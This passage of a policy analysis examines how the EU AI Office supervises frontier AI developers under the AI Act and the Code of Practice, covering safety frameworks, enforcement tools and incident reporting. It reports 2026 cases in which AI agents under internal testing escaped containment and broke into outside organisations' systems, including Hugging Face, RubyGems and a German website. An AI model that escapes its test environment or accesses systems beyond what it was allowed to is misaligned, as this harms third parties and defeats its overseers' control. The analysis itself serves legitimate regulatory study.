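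In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the final Code's measures with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The comparison is useful mainly as a baseline, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents predated the Code. By summer 2026, Anthropic had added its compliance framework, Google DeepMind had revised its framework, and Meta had published a new one, while xAI's had not changed.

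For the 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. The part on safety frameworks used four indicators, covering how firms identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the process. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Reviewers chose their own weights, so the grades are expert opinions on quality, not findings under the Code. OpenAI's grade was based on its 2025 Preparedness Framework, not the document it wrote for the Code.

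Mistral AI, a full signatory, received an F and had no public framework. This does not prove a breach, because the AI Office may have a Framework that Mistral has not published, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

The index found that frameworks had become more complete as legal deadlines approached, but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approached their red lines. Some of the firms made pausing depend on what competitors did. Measure 4.2 has no exception for competition, though a firm might try to build one into its definition of acceptable risk.

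Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, applied a stricter standard, scoring 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they acknowledge may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism is that the commitments are often too vague for anyone to tell whether a firm has kept them. This would be a problem for enforced self-regulation even if breaking a Framework were an offence.

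The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that firms' safety frameworks typically lack numerical risk thresholds, and that outside checks on whether firms follow their frameworks remain limited. It attributed this partly to the lack of standardised external audits.

### Should firms set their own limits?

The main argument for letting firms write their own Frameworks is that they know their own models best. A developer has seen the model in training, can test versions without safeguards, and knows which safeguards failed. Braithwaite also thought rules could reasonably differ between firms, because a single strict standard may lead firms with high compliance costs to risk the penalty rather than comply.

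But knowing what a model can do and how to control it does not obviously qualify a firm to decide how much danger other people should accept from a product it sells. A firm that is behind its competitors also has a strong reason to judge a risk acceptable.

Events at OpenAI in August 2026 support both sides of the debate over letting firms write their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, from its own tests and expert assessments, and a regulator probably would not have found out so quickly. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the document that contains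 the threshold for critical capabilities. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the rewrite, and the new rules could be stricter, but limits do not bind a company very tightly if it can revise them as it reaches them.

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy. A signatory that changes its Framework under the Code must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The new version must also be at least "state-of-the-art".

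#### State of the art

The phrase "state of the art" serves much the same purpose as approval in Braithwaite's model. The chapter defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond the best practice that providers accept among themselves, so a firm can't defend an outdated test by saying that its competitors use it too. Braithwaite used the phrase to mean existing practice. He imagined a mining law that would tell the regulator not to accept existing practice, because American coal miners were three times as likely as British ones to die at work.

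The "state of the art" standard is more useful for judging methods than for judging limits on risk. Experts can say whether a cyber evaluation is among the best available, but they would find it much harder to say what the state of the art is in deciding how small a chance of disaster to accept. A few large developers also do much of the research that defines the state of the art, so they have some influence over the standard that binds them.

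#### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test the model in addition to the firm's own staff. The evaluators may not depend on the firm financially or take direction from it on their conclusions. The firm must give them enough time, computing power and access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

A firm needs outside evaluators unless its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or unless it searched early and found no one qualified. A firm that found no one must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

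OpenAI's summary says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which is weaker than the Code's requirement. The evaluators cannot stop a release, but the firm must include any available reports from them in the Model Report and explain whether and how their input affected its decision. After the release, the firm must give outside researchers free access for further testing, with the same exception for similarly safe models. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

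#### Who can say no

Commitment 8 limits discretion inside the firm. Measure 8.1 divides the work into overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring those who own them, and providing assurance that risk management works. A firm is presumed to satisfy the measure if, among other things, a board committee or other independent body oversees risk management and the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development.

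These arrangements leave room for interpretation, because firms may allocate the responsibilities to suit their structure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets Commitment 8 by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The report is a legal study with recommendations and cannot add duties to the Act, but the AI Office is likely to ask a firm that departs from the checklist to explain why.

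Several firms would benefit from clearer lines of responsibility. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of executive leadership. OpenAI makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI does not explain in its summary whether those directors could stop a release that the parent company had approved.

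## How the AI Office supervises the firms

Because the AI Office does not approve Frameworks in advance, it has to influence firms afterwards by asking questions and imposing consequences if the answers are poor. Its powers largely fit a strategy called responsive regulation.

### The enforcement pyramid

Braithwaite set out this strategy with the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), ten years after his article on enforced self-regulation. Regulators had long disagreed over whether to persuade firms or punish them. Ayres and Braithwaite thought either policy would fail if a regulator applied it to every firm. Some firms want to obey the law, and punishing them for honest mistakes destroys their goodwill. Others obey only when it is profitable, and they will exploit a regulator that never goes beyond persuasion.

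The regulator should therefore cooperate first, get tougher if the firm does not cooperate, and ease off once it does. This is close to the "tit for tat" strategy in game theory. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the broad base because most regulation should happen there. Above that were a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and finally loss of the licence.

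The enforcement pyramid works only if firms believe that the regulator can and will escalate to harsher sanctions. A regulator whose only sanction is to close a firm will rarely dare to use it, and firms know this, so the pyramid needs intermediate sanctions.

Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that a regulator on close terms with firms might come to serve the firms' interests. They wanted public interest groups to see the regulator's information, join its negotiations and have the same right to sue as the regulator. The AI Act gives outsiders far fewer rights. Firms that build products on a model may lodge a complaint against its provider, and a scientific panel of independent experts may alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, but public interest groups have no right to join the Office's talks with providers.

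### What the AI Office can do

The Act contains no pyramid, but its tools are easy to arrange as one.

| Step | Tool | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signatory Taskforce and informal talks | Throughout |
| 2 | Requests for documents and information (Article 91) | Since August 2026 |
| 3 | Evaluation of the model itself (Article 92) | None |
| 4 | Requests to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | None |
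| 5 | Fines (Article 101) | None |

The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. It can also talk informally with any provider, or open what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" before making a formal demand.

The AI Office doesn't have to use every step in order, though the Act makes some steps depend on others. The Office may evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies, but only if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. In either case it can demand access to the model through a programming interface or to the source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission may ask for measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If the provider then offers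 commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, which is the kind of de-escalation that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The percentage therefore sets the limit for any firm with a turnover above €500 million, and a firm with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a request for corrective measures.

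Ayres and Braithwaite put closing the business at the top of their pyramid. The AI Act instead provides for a request to withdraw, backed by a fine for refusal. A firm that earned much more than 3% of its turnover in the EU might find the fine cheaper than leaving the market, although continued refusal would presumably bring further fines.

The powers matter less at first for models released before August 2025, because their providers have until August 2027 to comply, as Dipshan notes in *‘General Purpose’ AI Providers Must Now Comply With EU AI Act*.

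### From talks to formal requests

The AI Office could do little except talk during the first year, when it had promised signatories good-faith treatment. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, calls its supervision in that period "very cooperative". In May 2026, Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to learn more about its Mythos model and ask for access to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). At the end of July, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, the Commission was again holding talks, this time with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

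The AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Some later reports say 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already covered the requests on 26 August.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv what the AI Office wanted to know from some developers of the most advanced models:

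- how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

A larger group had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. MLex reports that more than 30 firms in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, and Euractiv's account suggests that most of the requests were about copyright. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the summary of their training content or had not answered earlier informal questions. Virkkunen also said that some providers received no request about safety because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. In both cases the AI Office treated firms according to how they had responded so far, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

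Euractiv reports that if a firm does not answer a first request, the Commission can send a second and then fine the firm if it still does not answer. The procedure is similar in EU competition law, where a firm that ignores a simple request faces no fine until the Commission has adopted a formal decision requiring an answer.

Euronews reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reports that both firms had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear how far these requests were new, since Virkkunen described their subjects in October in almost the same terms as in August. The AI Office questioned both firms even though they had signed the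 whole Code.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### Reporting serious incidents

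Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under Commitment 9 of the Code, signatories accept specific deadlines for a first report, which run from the moment the firm learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model;
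- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

A reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm is enough for the firm to report. If some of the required details are missing, it records that fact and reports what it knows, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. It then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

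The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are clearer than the threshold for what counts as one. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law, and does not list hacking as such. The Code's five-day reporting category does include hacking, but only if the breach is "serious", so a firm can reasonably doubt whether a break-in that did little damage qualifies.

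#### The cases of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack came from agents it had been testing internally. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report but might not require one for future incidents.

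Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google described a similar case involving Gemini and three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Unauthorised access to three organisations looks like a cybersecurity breach, but whether each breach was serious depends on what the model did after gaining access. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including whether the incidents had affected organisations based in the EU.

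The RubyGems case is the hardest for the reporting system. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation and that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

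OpenAI probably had nothing to report if its account is right. If the researchers are right, whether it had to report the incident depends on how serious an attempted attack must be to count. Either way, the AI Office would have had trouble asking about the incident if outsiders had not found it.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a German-language website and used it as a chat forum. On 8 September, The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission had "indeed received an incident report", but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the takeover. A late report might explain part of the difference.

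Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, because the Hugging Face breach, which the company did report, was the most serious of its known cases. In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal process for reporting incidents faster.

OpenAI may also avoid a fine because of the dates. The duty to report has applied since August 2025, but the RubyGems activity took place in May and the Hugging Face breach in July, before the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August 2026. A firm could argue that the Commission cannot punish a failure to comply that ended before that date. The Commission would have a better case if the firm still had not reported an incident after that date, or gave misleading answers about it.

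### Do the duties cover models still in testing?

The break-ins happened while the firms were testing, and Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the firm places it on the market. A firm places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. On this reading, the AI Office has no authority over a developer's own experiments, even if they go badly wrong.

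This argument is weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol. The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers testing before a model's release, so it does not obviously cover further tests of a model already on the EU market.

The unreleased model is a harder case. It is also more important, because an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident, according to OpenAI's technical report. Andrš quotes that finding in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that companies cannot assume a model is exempt just because they keep it in-house. The Act gives this view some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its release and use. Recital 97 exempts a provider's own model used only for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not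 affect people's rights. A model that helps to build or run a commercial product might not qualify for this exemption.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, finds four ways to read the Act as covering internal use. It also examines the objections and treats the exception for scientific research as especially complex.

The Code's safety chapter is clearer, as signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 define that lifecycle as starting with the main training run. But neither document can extend the Act, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have promised more in the Code than the Commission can enforce.

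The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8), last sentence). The AI Office could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agents reached other organisations' computers. This argument seems weak, because the Act defines real-world testing as something a firm sets up outside the laboratory to gather data, and nobody planned these escapes.

The Commission's best argument probably starts from the released models. A provider with a model on the market has to assess risks from the model's development and protect it against theft, so the AI Office can ask how the provider contains the agents that run on it. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission applies Article 55 to a model that was never released, the Court of Justice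 may have to decide whether the article covers it.

### Is the threat of escalation credible?

The AI Office has shown that it will send formal requests and press firms whose answers it finds inadequate. It has not yet shown that it can evaluate a frontier model when the developer objects, nor has the Commission shown that it will fine a developer.

The AI Office may have too few staff to supervise the firms well. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the office's powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), whereas the safety chapter's chairs had asked for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. Hiring outside experts would help, but the office's own staff would still have to choose the questions and judge the answers. Reading replies from more than 30 firms is a lot of work for a small staff.

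The AI Office also depends heavily on what firms tell it. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out. Requests under Article 91 reduce this problem because a misleading answer can bring a fine, but the AI Office has to know what to ask. Mätzler reports that the Office has introduced tools for complaints and whistleblowers, opened a reporting channel for firms that build on others' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The whistleblower tool may prove the most useful of these, since an employee could have told the AI Office about RubyGems months before the security researchers published.

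Political pressure could make the Commission hesitate even when it has good evidence. In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code. That July, dozens of European executives asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, and its powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. Imposing a fine under such pressure would be harder. After the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 under the EU's law on online platforms, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country.

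The industry's position has since become less uniform. Soares reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower AI development, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Firms that publicly ask for restraint are in a weak position to object to questions about containment, though they might still fight a fine.

The Commission says its existing rules are sufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission is ready to "take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that current safeguards were "entirely inadequate". Both statements could be true, since the Commission may have enough legal power but not yet have used it to change what firms do.

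For now, the AI Office's threat to question firms seems credible, but its threat to go further seems uncertain. Opening formal investigations would put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic even without a fine, because each would have to defend its containment of agents under legal scrutiny. The Commission would also take a risk, because if it lost a case on the exclusion for testing, every developer would know that the AI Office has no authority over testing inside the lab.

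### Revising the Code

The Code does not appear to have changed since July 2025, despite the incidents. Its safety chairs suggested a two-year review, which would fall in mid-2027. A new version could define a serious cybersecurity breach more precisely and state explicitly that signatories must report incidents in internal tests, but it could not bring those tests within the Act if the Act excludes them.
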